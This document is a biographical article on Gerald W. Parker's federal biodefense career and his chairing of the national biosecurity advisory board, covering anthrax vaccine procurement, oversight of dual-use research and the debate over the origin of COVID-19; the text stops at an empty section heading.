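# The career of Gerald W. Parker, from Army biodefense to White House pandemic policy

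## Veterinary training and Army biodefense work, 1977 to 2004

Gerald W. Parker Jr. is an American veterinarian and physiologist who worked for the federal government for 36 years, mostly on defenses against dangerous diseases. He was first an Army officer and then a senior civilian official in three departments. He later led biosecurity programs at Texas A&M University and chaired the federal board that advises on dangerous biological research. In 2025 he returned to government and worked at the White House for about six months.

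### Biodefense and the Army's laboratory

Biodefense, Parker's field, covers the measures a country takes to detect, prevent, treat and recover from biological threats. These can be natural epidemics, laboratory accidents or deliberate attacks, and it is often hard to tell at first which has occurred. In 1984 a cult in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, and at least 751 people fell ill. Health officials thought an attack unlikely and learned that the contamination was deliberate only when a cult member confessed about a year later. Parker described the case in his written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Attribution for Natural and Unnatural Emerging Infectious Diseases of Unknown Origin* (2023).

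Specialists distinguish biosafety from biosecurity. Biosafety is the set of practices that protect laboratory workers and the public from accidental infection. It failed at Sverdlovsk in the Soviet Union in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military weapons plant and killed at least 66 people. Parker, relying on a defector's account, told the subcommittee that someone had left out an air filter (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *Challenges and Opportunities to Investigating the Origins of Pandemics*, 2024). Biosecurity is meant to keep pathogens, and knowledge about them, away from people who would use them to do harm. It includes locks, inventories and the vetting of scientists with access to them.

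Laboratories work at four biosafety levels, with higher levels for more dangerous pathogens. High-containment laboratories operate at either of the two strictest levels, BSL-3 and BSL-4. At BSL-4, staff at the Army's laboratory wear full-body suits kept at higher pressure than the surrounding air, so that air flows out if a suit tears. Much of the work in high-containment laboratories aims to develop medical countermeasures, which are vaccines, drugs or diagnostic tests against biological, chemical or similar threats.

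The US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) is the Army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The United States also had an offensive biological weapons program, with laboratories on the same post, until President Nixon renounced the weapons in 1969. The country destroyed its stockpile and in 1972 signed the treaty that bans such weapons. Defensive medical research continued, most of it unclassified, and USAMRIID received money to hire scientists who were losing their jobs in the weapons laboratories. Its mission covers both biological weapons and natural infections that need special containment. By the late 1990s it was the largest biocontainment laboratory in the Defense Department, according to *Gerald W. Parker, D.V.M., Ph.D*, the official biography it published while Parker was commander.

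An army has practical reasons to employ veterinarians at such an institute. The institute has worked on anthrax, Q fever and Rift Valley fever, all livestock diseases that also infect people. Veterinarians also help with testing. In the 1950s the Army exposed volunteers to Q fever, which antibiotics can usually cure, but nobody could do the same with inhaled anthrax. Most of the evidence that a countermeasure works therefore has to come from animals, and someone has to recognize when a monkey is sick and judge how closely its illness resembles a human one.

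Veterinarians also ran the institute for much of this period. David Huxsoll commanded it from 1983 to 1990. Parker succeeded David Franz, who commanded it from 1995 to 1998 and wrote the chapter on toxins in the Army textbook *Medical Aspects of Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

### From veterinary school to the laboratory

Parker is a native of San Antonio. According to a 2016 congressional witness biography, *Gerald W. Parker, Jr., DVM, PhD*, he earned a bachelor's degree in veterinary medicine at Texas A&M University in 1976 and his Doctor of Veterinary Medicine degree there in 1977, the year he began his Army service. He did not go straight into biodefense. At the 2023 hearing he said he had not yet entered the field when the Sverdlovsk accident happened, and the earliest post in his official Army biography dates from 1982, when he joined USAMRIID as an associate investigator.

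The institute was then starting a program, prompted by Sverdlovsk, to improve the existing anthrax vaccine, and other groups there had begun to study toxins, the poisons that living things produce. One of these was T-2, which comes from molds that grow on grain. Parker is listed fifth among seven authors on *Pathophysiology of Acute T-2 Intoxication in the Cynomolgus Monkey*, an institute report by Bunner, Wannemacher and colleagues. The report examines what acute poisoning does to a monkey's body and compares this with the effects in rats, as a test of how well the rat can serve as a model. Monkeys are scarce and expensive, so if a rat's organs fail in much the same way, researchers can do the early work on a treatment in rats and save the monkeys for promising candidates.

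Parker's best-documented laboratory research is a heart study published in *Circulation Research* in February 1990, on which he was first author with four colleagues. He received his PhD in physiology from Baylor College of Medicine in Houston the same year, so the study very probably grew out of his doctoral work. It concerned ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's main chambers quiver instead of pumping and death follows within minutes unless someone restores the rhythm. Stress makes a heart more prone to it. In *Central β-Adrenergic Mechanisms May Modulate Ischemic Ventricular Fibrillation in Pigs*, Parker, Michael and colleagues (1990) asked whether part of that effect begins in the brain, with nerve signals that rely on noradrenaline.

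They worked with psychologically stressed pigs and closed off a main coronary artery for up to 15 minutes. They already knew that pigs that lasted 15 minutes usually did not fibrillate at all. They used propranolol, which blocks the receptors on which noradrenaline acts, to interfere with the brain's signals. The molecule has two mirror-image forms, and only the L form blocks those receptors strongly. The D form was therefore a good control, since any effect that came from another property of the drug ought to appear with it too. A third group received a plain salt solution.

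In the pigs that fibrillated, fibrillation began between 45 seconds and almost 14 minutes after the artery closed. The higher of two doses of the L form, injected into the fluid-filled cavities of the brain, delayed it compared with both the D form and the salt solution. The evidence is tentative, as the "may" in the paper's title suggests, but the brain's noradrenaline system does seem to help determine how soon an oxygen-starved heart fibrillates, at least in stressed pigs.

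Parker was back at Fort Detrick by the time the paper came out. He had begun his second tour at USAMRIID in 1988, serving as a principal investigator, then as chief of the Department of Physiology and Pharmacology and chief of the Toxinology Division. These were difficult years for the institute. In 1985 the Army had planned to raise its in-house budget from $34 million to $93.2 million by 1989 and build a new toxin laboratory, but cuts undid the plan within two years, and the Army never built the laboratory. A Senate subcommittee under Carl Levin criticized the Defense Department's management of biological safety, and congressional auditors concluded that the Army had spent research money on agents that were not confirmed threats, possibly duplicating civilian work.

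During the Gulf War of 1990 and 1991, USAMRIID supplied vaccines, drugs and advice, and trained six laboratory teams to identify biological agents in the field. Parker's official biographies list no role for him in this work. At the 2023 hearing, he said he made several trips in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, to Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm of the Soviet biological weapons program. He recalled that the scientists there were very good, but the money had run out and their laboratories were in great disrepair, which worried the American visitors.

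### Command of the institute, 1998 to 2000

Parker returned to USAMRIID for a third tour in 1995, as deputy commander. He then moved to its parent organization, the US Army Medical Research and Materiel Command, where he directed the research program on medical defense against chemical and biological weapons. He had earlier served as deputy director of the command's combat casualty care program and as a staff intern at the Pentagon, in the office of the Assistant Surgeon General for research and development. In March 1998, by then a colonel in the Veterinary Corps, he took command of USAMRIID.

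The public record of what the institute did under him is thin. It includes an article he wrote with Mark Kortepeter, of the institute's Operational Medicine Division, for a special issue of *Emerging Infectious Diseases*. *Potential Biological Weapons Threats* (Kortepeter and Parker, 1999) compares the infectivity or toxicity of possible agents with the quantity an attacker would need, and argues that this comparison shortens the list of agents that could cause mass casualties. The argument is useful to a laboratory with a limited budget, which must choose which vaccines to develop. The auditors of the late 1980s had complained about this sort of choice.

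In 2000 USAMRIID won the Department of the Army's Laboratory Excellence Award. Parker's Texas A&M profile, *Gerald Parker, Jr*, lists it among his major awards, noting that the institute received it "while under my command". The award went to the whole laboratory, and it is unclear how much of the credit belongs to Parker, who had commanded it for two years. The Army also awarded Parker himself the Legion of Merit in 2000 and again in 2004.

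Parker's command ended in 2000, but neither his biographies nor *COL Edward Eitzen*, USAMRIID's page on his successor, gives the month. Eitzen was a pediatrician who had set up the Operational Medicine Division in 1991. In 2001, Parker earned a Master of Science degree from the Industrial College of the Armed Forces, a Defense Department school for senior officers and officials. His degree was in "Resourcing the National Strategy", or how a country pays for and supplies its defense.

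### The anthrax letters

Parker had therefore been out of command for at least some months by September 18, 2001, the postmark date of the first anthrax letters. The attacks killed five people and sickened seventeen others, and more than 30,000 needed antibiotics as a precaution. Parker's exact post that autumn is uncertain. The 2016 witness biography lists a job as assistant deputy for medical research and development that is missing from the biography USAMRIID published in 1999, so he probably held it at some point after his command. The General Parker in news reports from those weeks was a different man, Major General John S. Parker, who headed the parent command.

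The fullest account of Gerald Parker's own part in the anthrax investigation is his testimony of February 2023. He recalled that health officials first attributed the illness to natural causes, even though the first patient had inhalational anthrax, which is extremely rare. When the FBI began to look for a source inside the United States, laboratory scientists denied that the spores were theirs and argued that they could have come from several places, including nature. Then genetic sequencing identified the Ames strain, and the investigation led back to USAMRIID. Parker wrote that "deflection turned to disbelief" and that he and most of his colleagues became more determined than ever to help the FBI find the culprit. He did not say what help he gave in those first months or claim to have led any part of the investigation.

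Other laboratories also held the Ames strain, so the sequence alone could not identify the sender. Parker made a similar point to the subcommittee, saying that the FBI had plenty of genomic information but needed all the other evidence to reach a conclusion. In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a USAMRIID scientist, had acted alone. Ivins killed himself before prosecutors could indict him, so the case never went to trial.

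The affair also hurt the institute's reputation for safety. Seven months after the attacks, inspectors from the parent command found anthrax contamination at three spots in one laboratory suite and determined that bacteria had also reached unprotected parts of the building. They called safety procedures lax and poorly documented. Parker had given up command about two years before the inspection.

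When the investigation began, the country had no high-containment laboratory reserved for forensic work and staffed by scientists with security clearances. USAMRIID served as the FBI's reference laboratory instead, an arrangement that became awkward once its own staff came under suspicion. By his own account, Parker helped build a dedicated laboratory, the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), and played a major role in arguing for its funding. He became its first director.

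The center specializes in microbial forensics, the use of a microbe's genome and other physical traces to work out where it came from and who might have handled it. Parker stressed that the same methods can also clear a suspect. He thought the work needed dedicated staff because investigators cannot wait for a research laboratory to find the time. The center had no building at first. From 2003 it rented a BSL-3 suite inside USAMRIID, where it supported the FBI, the intelligence agencies and others.

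In later years, Parker repeatedly cited the anthrax case when he argued for a standing federal system to trace the source of outbreaks. The Scowcroft Institute's *Dr. Gerry Parker Testimony* (2023), from Texas A&M, calls this task "bioattribution". He also had reservations about NBACC, telling the subcommittee in 2023 that it had probably narrowed to law enforcement work, although it was originally meant to serve the intelligence agencies too. The center's own laboratory at Fort Detrick began operations in 2008, four years after Parker left the Army.

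## Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, and the Pentagon, 2004 to 2013

Parker left the Army in 2004 and became a civilian official that spring. For almost ten years, under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, he belonged to the career Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service. Its members run offices and programs just below presidential appointees, and they usually stay when the presidency changes hands.

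### Homeland Security, 2004 to 2005

Parker's first civilian job was in the Science and Technology Directorate, the research arm of the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to an official biography, *Dr. Gerald Parker*, he worked at the department from April 2004 to July 2005, but neither that biography nor his later ones gives his title there. The directorate managed NBACC, the forensic center that he had helped plan. In February 2005 the Department of Homeland Security (2005) announced that it had completed the environmental review for the center's building at Fort Detrick. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007) noted that the center's programs still seemed to be changing, and that earlier budget rounds had produced conflicting information about them.

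The directorate also assessed biological threats and risks, hoping that other departments would plan their programs around the results. In *Statement for the Record*, written for a House hearing on the directorate, Parker (2017) recalled that this worked at first. Over time the other agencies became unwilling to let DHS coordinate them, and he conceded that the directorate could have been more collegial and transparent. He concluded that biodefense needed strong leadership from the White House, and he has argued for it repeatedly since.

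In 2005 Michael Chertoff, the new secretary of homeland security, began a reorganization study called the Second Stage Review, and Parker chaired its biodefense group. The group recommended that a chief medical officer oversee and coordinate the department's biodefense work. In *Statement for the Record*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Parker (2022) traced the creation of that office "at least in part" to the review. The office is the most concrete result on record from his 15 months at DHS. In 2018 DHS moved the officer's missions into a new office for countering weapons of mass destruction.

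### The preparedness office and the 2006 act

In July 2005 Parker moved to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) as the second-ranking official in its emergency preparedness office. The office coordinated the department's work on public health emergencies, dealt with the White House and the states, and bought medical countermeasures. When Parker (2006) testified about anthrax in May 2006, he was principal deputy to the assistant secretary for public health emergency preparedness. Several of his biographies call him principal deputy assistant secretary for preparedness and response from 2005 onward, but that title did not yet exist in 2005.

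Hurricane Katrina struck less than two months after he arrived. His biography on the page of a center he directed, the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs' *Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center*, credits him with coordinating federal medical and public health responses to the 2009 influenza pandemic, the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and hurricanes from Katrina to Alex. This fits the duties of his post, but the biography does not describe any decision he made in these emergencies, so his share in what went well or badly is unclear.

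Katrina led to a change in the office. According to a statement at a later U.S. Senate hearing, Congress used the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act to create the position of Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response (ASPR) in the storm's aftermath. The abbreviation came to refer to both the official and the office. President Bush signed the act in December 2006, and the Senate confirmed Craig Vanderwagen as assistant secretary. Parker stayed on as deputy, and the Texas A&M College of Veterinary Medicine & Biomedical Sciences describes him as the first principal deputy under the new law.

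The new office was larger than the old one. In *HHS Update on the Advanced Development and Procurement of Medical Countermeasures*, Parker (2007) told Congress that HHS had already taken over the National Disaster Medical System, which sends medical teams to disaster areas, and was moving programs to the office from another of its agencies. HHS was also setting up a board of outside experts, including some from industry, to advise it on biological and other threats. The most important addition was the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), a new part of ASPR with the power to fund late-stage drug and vaccine development. Congress had created BARDA because the existing system for buying countermeasures was working poorly.

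### The anthrax vaccine contract

Governments are almost the only buyers for an anthrax vaccine, so companies have little reason to develop one. Project BioShield, which Congress enacted in 2004, was supposed to guarantee a market, with $5.6 billion set aside over ten years. DHS decided which agents posed a serious threat to the country, and HHS could then sign a contract for a countermeasure up to eight years before it expected the product to be licensed. HHS paid the company when it delivered usable doses.

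In November 2004, eight months before Parker came to HHS, the department awarded BioShield's largest contract to VaxGen, a small biotechnology company. The $877.5 million contract was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, enough to give 25 million people three doses each. The licensed vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and then a yearly booster. VaxGen's vaccine used a single purified anthrax protein, and much of the research behind it came from USAMRIID, Parker's old institute.

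When Parker defended the contract before a House subcommittee in May 2006, VaxGen was well behind schedule, and HHS had just postponed the first delivery to late 2008. He told members that delays in accelerated programs were "not unexpected or unprecedented". He pointed out that a new smallpox vaccine had also run late, but the government had eventually received its full order. In the meantime, HHS was buying 10 million doses of BioThrax.

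The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, was less confident. Its witness, Keith Rhodes, objected that HHS had bought the vaccine before tests of its safety and the immune response it produced were complete. He also thought the schedule left little room for delay and that payment on delivery put the whole financial burden on the company, as Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006) reported. GAO (2006) warned that other companies were watching and might stay away if the contract went badly. HHS canceled the contract that December after VaxGen missed a milestone.

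Parker had to explain the failure to a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security on April 18, 2007. The transcript was published as *Can BioShield Effectively Procure Medical Countermeasures That Safeguard the Nation?* (2009). The subcommittee's chairman, James Langevin, was already annoyed that HHS had sent its written testimony at 9:30 the night before and that VaxGen was absent. VaxGen had put $175 million of its own money into the vaccine, but HHS would not agree that the company could testify without consequences for its settlement with HHS.

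Langevin asked whether HHS had raised its requirements when it changed the contract in May 2006. VaxGen had told him that it had missed some targets, but also that HHS had moved the goalposts. "The goalpost was not moved," Parker answered, saying HHS had only given the company more time. The original contract referred to "contingency use" of an unlicensed vaccine and the revision to "emergency use", but in his view the two terms carried the same requirements. When Langevin pressed him on whether the change had added a clinical trial, Parker replied that if it had, the trial was "far into the future".

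GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007), published six months after the hearing, casts doubt on part of that answer. It concluded that when HHS signed the contract, nobody, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), knew exactly what data the FDA would require before allowing emergency use of the vaccine. The FDA worked out its requirements later, while HHS's own plans for using the vaccine were changing. The contract's standard may have stayed the same, as Parker maintained, but VaxGen learned what it had to do to meet that standard only after work had begun.

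GAO also blamed VaxGen, which lacked expertise in formulating a vaccine and keeping it stable, lost key staff, and accepted the contract's terms although its officials understood that their chances were limited. The contract called for 25 million doses within two years, which GAO thought unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. HHS officials told the auditors that they had been 80 to 90 percent confident of success, a figure based on subjective judgment.

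Michael McCaul, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked why HHS had chosen VaxGen, which had no record of producing a vaccine, over the maker of BioThrax. Parker had a stronger case on this point. The Institute of Medicine had recommended developing a newer vaccine, so the competition was open only to second-generation products, and a panel of government and outside experts had given VaxGen the highest technical score. This explains why VaxGen won, but not why HHS placed such a large order so early. When another member asked, Parker also admitted that the stockpile did not yet hold enough of the older vaccine. He stressed that antibiotics were the first line of defense, and HHS had enough for about 40 million people.

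### The argument over BARDA

The hearing also covered drugs for acute radiation syndrome, the illness that follows a very high dose of radiation. HHS had withdrawn a request for them in March 2007. Richard Hollis, whose company had spent $85 million on a candidate drug and two and a half years in the purchasing process, gave his experience with BioShield an F. James Davis of Human Genome Sciences, which had won a contract for an anthrax treatment, gave it "a solid B".

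Hollis complained that HHS wanted too much evidence before it would commit to buying a product. The law required enough data to support a reasonable conclusion that the product could be licensed within eight years, but he argued that HHS was demanding close to the evidence needed for full approval. That evidence comes from expensive late trials, which investors would not pay for until the company had a purchase contract. Parker replied that HHS needed "very convincing data" and a strong manufacturing plan, because the fund was fixed and a single countermeasure could cost between $800 million and $1.5 billion. HHS's caution is understandable, because it had bought too early from VaxGen and the purchase had gone badly. But when Representative Donna Christensen asked Parker to define "BioShield eligible", a phrase that Hollis said officials kept using, he answered only that the term did not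 come from the department's requests for proposals.

Parker attributed all these failures mainly to a gap in public funding. The National Institutes of Health paid for early research and BioShield bought products near the end of development, but no established source of public money covered the large trials and manufacturing work in between. People in the industry called this gap the "valley of death". BARDA could fund that work and back several candidates at once, so that one failure would not end a whole program. Under the new law, HHS could also pay companies as they reached milestones. For 2008, the administration asked Congress for $189 million for this advanced development.

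Hollis thought this would make things worse because one agency would decide which technologies received support, and taxpayers would bear losses that investors had been willing to bear. Senator Richard Burr, who designed BARDA, argued in a submitted statement that companies needed the government to accept some of the risk because it was usually their only customer. GAO's account of VaxGen better supports Parker and Burr, at least for small companies, because the purchase contract had cut short development work that the National Institutes of Health was still funding. But VaxGen also needed to know what the FDA wanted, and more money would not have solved that problem. GAO recommended that HHS state its critical requirements at the start of future purchases, and the department generally agreed.

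HHS was slower to examine its own mistakes. Parker's written statement in April described lessons the department had already incorporated into its plans, and he told members that it was reviewing the purchase. GAO found that ASPR and the other HHS agencies involved had still not completed any formal review of what went wrong. It also found that ASPR wanted to keep three lots of expired BioThrax for emergency use, which FDA rules prohibited. Without better management, more than $100 million worth of the vaccine could expire each year. GAO proposed that HHS share a stock with the Defense Department, which vaccinated troops regularly and could use the oldest doses first.

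### Pandemic influenza

Parker has been much more positive about the government's preparations for pandemic influenza. These grew out of concern about H5N1, a bird flu virus that had begun to infect and kill people. The White House issued a national strategy in November 2005 and a detailed plan the following May, which assigned each of more than 300 actions to a department. According to Parker, Congress approved about $6 billion in emergency money, the first time it had funded preparations before a pandemic began. Some departments resented the plan as White House micromanagement, and he conceded that "maybe it did at times" override their authority. But he thought it had overcome the divisions between agencies better than anything before it. He was more critical of the committee that HHS had set up in 2006 to coordinate countermeasures, saying it had become "overwhelmed with its own bureaucratic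 weight", although he had promoted it to Congress in 2007.

One aim of the influenza plan was to be able to make enough vaccine for the entire population within six months of a dangerous virus emerging. Manufacturers traditionally grow the virus in eggs, and the government wanted them to move to cell-based methods. The change proved harder and more expensive than officials had expected. By Parker's account, the program led to only two approved vaccines made with newer methods, and most influenza vaccines still came from eggs in 2022.

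The 2009 H1N1 pandemic was the first real test of the preparations. Parker recalled that BARDA had every major influenza vaccine maker under contract and producing within weeks. His testimony does not cover how soon the doses reached patients, which is at least as important. The comparison with anthrax is also a little unfair to BioShield, since these companies already made influenza vaccine every year, while VaxGen had to develop a new product.

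### The Pentagon, 2010 to 2013

In 2010 Parker returned to the Defense Department as deputy assistant secretary of defense for chemical and biological defense. He was responsible for strategies to protect service members from emerging diseases and biological and chemical weapons. He also oversaw the Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which had a budget of $1.4 billion, according to Vital Record's *DOD senior executive to lead national public health preparedness initiatives*, a Texas A&M announcement of his next job. Vital Record's *Parker named Interim Director of the Institute for Infectious Animal Diseases* (2015) adds that he coordinated the program with other agencies and international partners.

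Neither article names a program that he started, changed or defended, and there is much less on record about his decisions here than about his work at HHS. He received the Distinguished Executive Presidential Rank Award in 2009 for leading implementation of the 2006 preparedness act, and the Secretary of Defense Medal for Meritorious Civilian Service in 2013.

His Pentagon post also involved him in the debate over research that could be misused. The *Ex Officios Roster* (2012) lists him as the Defense Department's representative on the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a federal advisory board he later chaired.

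## Texas A&M and the national board on dangerous research, 2013 to 2024

Parker left the Pentagon in 2013 for Texas A&M University, where he had trained as a veterinarian, and became a vice president of its health science center. He later moved to the veterinary college as associate dean for Global One Health. The One Health approach treats human, animal and environmental health as one connected problem. He also directed a program on pandemic and biosecurity policy at the university's Bush School of Government and Public Service. He served on the Texas governor's task force on infectious disease, according to a biography on the website of the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, *Gerald W. Parker, Jr., DVM, PhD*.

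During the COVID-19 pandemic, Parker returned to HHS as senior adviser to the assistant secretary for preparedness and response. He held the post from August 2020 to February 2021, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic's *Strengthening Biosafety and Biosecurity Standards* (2023), the transcript of a hearing at which he testified. The transcript does not include the advice he gave. He later described Operation Warp Speed, the federal program that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production, as a rare success among many failures in the government's response.

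### The advisory board and its 2023 report

His most influential work in these years was for the NSABB, the biosecurity advisory board on which he had once represented the Defense Department. The board has up to 25 voting members from outside the government and advises federal departments at their request (Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair*, 2025). It cannot make policy or stop an experiment. Parker was its chair by February 2022, according to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022).

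Much of the board's work concerns dual-use research of concern (DURC), which is legitimate life-science research whose results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. A related dispute concerns gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. Parker found that term confusing. Most such work is routine and safe if laboratories follow the guidelines, and he wanted tighter control only of the few experiments that could enable a pathogen to cause a pandemic.

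The government had regulated this research piecemeal. It adopted policies on dual use research of concern in 2012 and 2014, after two groups of scientists altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between mammals. The policies applied only to work that involved one of 15 listed agents and one of seven kinds of experiment. A series of accidents at leading American laboratories then prompted the White House to pause funding for some influenza and coronavirus experiments. A 2017 policy ended the pause but required a further review, above the level of the funding agency, for research that might produce a pathogen with pandemic potential.

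HHS was the only department to adopt the 2017 policy, and its agencies referred only three projects for this review between 2017 and 2019. Parker suggested in written testimony to a Senate committee in July 2024 that a lack of guidance and money might partly explain the low number. The number alone is weak evidence that the agencies referred too few projects, since research of this kind is rare and Parker had acknowledged in 2023 that nobody knew how many they should have referred.

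In February 2022 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked the board to review all these policies. Slides by NSABB (2023) list Parker and the epidemic specialist Syra Madad as co-chairs of the working group on the 2017 policy. The board debated a draft in public on January 27, 2023.

The most important proposal was a new definition of a potential pandemic pathogen. Under the 2017 policy, a pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. A virus like the one that causes COVID-19, which spread around the world but killed only a small share of the people it infected, might not have qualified. The draft in NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2023) lowered both thresholds to "moderately or highly" and joined them with "and/or", so that either trait could be enough. The pathogen would also have to pose a severe threat to public health, the health system or national security.

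The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for disease surveillance and vaccine development, with a faster review for urgent work. For DURC, it proposed dropping the list of 15 agents and covering any experiment on a human, animal or plant pathogen that was likely to have one of the seven worrying effects. Equivalent rules would apply to privately funded research. The members present approved the report unanimously, subject to changes. NIH's *Statement on the Final Report of the National Science Advisory Board* (2023) announced on March 6 that the final version had gone to the secretary of HHS. The final report had 12 recommendations, one fewer than the draft, probably because the board had merged two of them, as it had discussed.

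### The virologists' case and Parker's reply

The day before the January meeting, 150 virologists argued against burdening researchers needlessly in a commentary, "Virology under the Microscope". They warned that cumbersome regulation would lead to "unwarranted constraints on pandemic preparation and response" (quoted in Zimmer and Mueller, *The New York Times*, 2023).

Several scientists made more specific objections at the meeting. Seema Lakdawala, a virologist at Emory University, said it is difficult to predict how well a virus will spread among people. She also feared that ending the surveillance exemption would slow the already overstretched monitoring of bird flu. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought the new standard relied on knowledge scientists do not have, so far more work would end up in review. Even Mark Denison, a board member who joined the unanimous vote, worried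 that the draft might be too broad and that it had no quick way to clear harmless experiments.

Scientists were divided over the report. The American Society for Microbiology welcomed the board's work in *ASM Commends NSABB's Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework* (2023). In a letter published by the Center for Health Security (2023), the signatories complained that the draft had left out several of the most important reforms they wanted.

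Parker answered the critics in written testimony to a House subcommittee in October 2023. He wrote that the opposition came from the few scientists and institutions doing especially dangerous work, and from their supporters. He argued that the government should consider their concerns on the merits, but that its first duty was to the public, who would suffer in a laboratory-made pandemic and had never consented to the risk. He wanted agencies to fund safer ways of answering the same scientific questions.

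He also doubted the benefits of this research, telling the subcommittee that it had not contributed significantly to pandemic preparedness and that while he was a leader at ASPR such studies "did not affect any of our vaccine development decisions". He did not name the studies. The best-known bird flu experiments appeared in 2012, two years after he had left ASPR for the Pentagon, so his experience there as deputy is not much of a guide to their value. The following year he argued more convincingly that a vaccine designed against a laboratory-made virus is useful only if a natural virus evolves in the same way, which he considered unlikely.

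At the Senate hearing in July 2024, Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, gave a more concrete example of a benefit (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Risky Research*, 2025). To develop treatments, scientists need laboratory animals that develop a humanlike disease, and they often have to modify a virus before it will produce one. They cannot always predict what else the modification will do.

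Her example also supports the virologists' complaint about scope, which Parker never fully answered. If experts cannot tell in advance which changes are dangerous, rules meant for a very small group of experiments will also cover many others. Parker accepted that the rules would depend heavily on expert judgment. He thought the extra reviews were worth the trouble because the worst possible accident was much worse than a delay.

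### The origin of COVID-19

This old dispute had become much more bitter because many people suspected that a laboratory had caused the pandemic. In his written testimony of October 2023, Parker described two main explanations, a natural jump from animals to people and a research-related accident, and wrote that "both are plausible". He blamed the Chinese Communist Party for the lack of an answer, accusing it of deception and of destroying evidence.

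He believed that an open international investigation begun in January 2020 could have found the origin quickly. Scientists had needed only a few months to identify an intermediate animal source for SARS, a related disease, in the 2002–2003 outbreak. His view may be too optimistic if the source was a laboratory. The FBI investigated the 2001 anthrax letters in its own country and still took about seven years to name a culprit.

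Parker considered it clear that the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the Chinese laboratory suspected as the source of the virus, had done "unnecessarily dangerous research", some of it with American federal money and without adequate oversight. Such research does not show that the virus came from there. At the 2024 hearing, Robert Redfield, who directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention when the pandemic began, testified that he believed a laboratory leak had caused it. For the same hearing, Parker wrote only that the virus "may have emerged from a laboratory research incident".

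Parker wanted a bipartisan commission, like the one that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001, to assess the origin of COVID-19 with the remaining evidence and review the government's response to the pandemic. He had already proposed a standing system to trace future outbreaks. He relied mostly on diplomacy for dealing with other countries, and admitted to the House subcommittee that he had no good answer on enforcement. He did not think domestic reform should wait until the origin of COVID-19 was settled, since an accident was possible whether or not one had happened in Wuhan.

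### A proposal under the 2024 policy

On May 6, 2024, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replaced the earlier policies with a single one on dual use research of concern (DURC) and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPPs). A PEPP is a pathogen that someone has altered, created or revived in a way that could enable it to cause a pandemic. The policy was due to take effect in spring 2025, but an executive order displaced it that May. In his Senate testimony, Parker called the policy "a significant step forward" but also listed many weaknesses.

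By his account, the White House adopted much of what the board had proposed. For DURC, it kept a list of agents but expanded it from 15 to all 68 "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that federal law already regulates most strictly, plus most others in the two highest risk groups of the NIH guidelines. For PEPPs, it accepted that moderate disease could be enough, but the pathogen also had to be capable of wide and uncontrollable spread, which the board's "and/or" had not strictly required. It removed the blanket exemptions for vaccines and surveillance, with an exception for public health emergencies.

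Suppose a university virologist had applied for federal money to study how an animal virus adapts to new hosts, and the work might have produced a virus able to spread widely among people. She would have had to identify that risk herself before anyone else reviewed the proposal. The policy would have applied even though her original virus was harmless to people, because it covered what the experiment could reasonably be expected to produce. If she had recognized the danger only after starting, she would have had to pause the work.

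Parker agreed that scientists should have this responsibility, since they know their research best. But he could not tell from the policy whether anyone would catch a project its investigator failed to flag. Many researchers did not know the rules well, and a few might try to avoid them. He asked how the government would verify that its trust was "well placed".

If she had reported the risk, a review body at her university would have checked her judgment and compared the risks with the benefits. It would also have written a plan to reduce the risks, including those of publishing the results. Parker's main objection here was that universities would have new duties but no new funds, and he warned that "unfunded mandates often fail". Universities generally pay for biosafety out of overhead, where it competes with their other expenses. He also complained that the policy did not specify a role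 for the biosafety officers and committees that universities already had, and that reviewers still had no agreed standard for weighing risks against benefits.

Parker thought Congress could afford to help by moving existing money into biosafety. Regulating all the select agents cost $26.5 million in 2016, a little over half of one percent of the $4.7 billion research budget of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which is just one part of NIH. These figures leave out what universities spend on compliance. Parker was worried about that cost but gave no estimate of it.

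The university would next have sent its analysis to the agency considering the grant. A senior official there could approve an ordinary DURC project, but the agency would have had to refer a possible PEPP to a review board in its parent department. Parker was not convinced that agencies would do this more reliably than they had under the 2017 policy, because it was unclear how departments would audit them. Each department would also design its own process, so a university might have to follow several sets of procedures. Agencies could cut off funding to researchers who broke the rules, but had hesitated to use such penalties in the past.

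The department's board would have made a recommendation, and an assistant secretary or equivalent official at the funding agency would have made the final decision. Parker objected that even this review was not independent of the departments that paid for the research. The public would have learned about the experiment from an annual report, possibly after it was over. The policy gave the virologist no new duty to warn local health officials before she began, although they could have watched for unusual illness nearby. It also did not require her to report laboratory accidents.

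She could have avoided most of this process by working with private money at an institution that received no federal funds. Even at a university with federal grants, the new policy was weaker on privately funded projects than the 2014 policy, which had covered them directly. The new policy only required the university to attest that it applied the same internal controls to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* explains that some federal rules are only guidance, which agencies can apply to the research they fund but not to other work. Parker accepted that closing this gap would take an act of Congress.

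### The remedies he proposed

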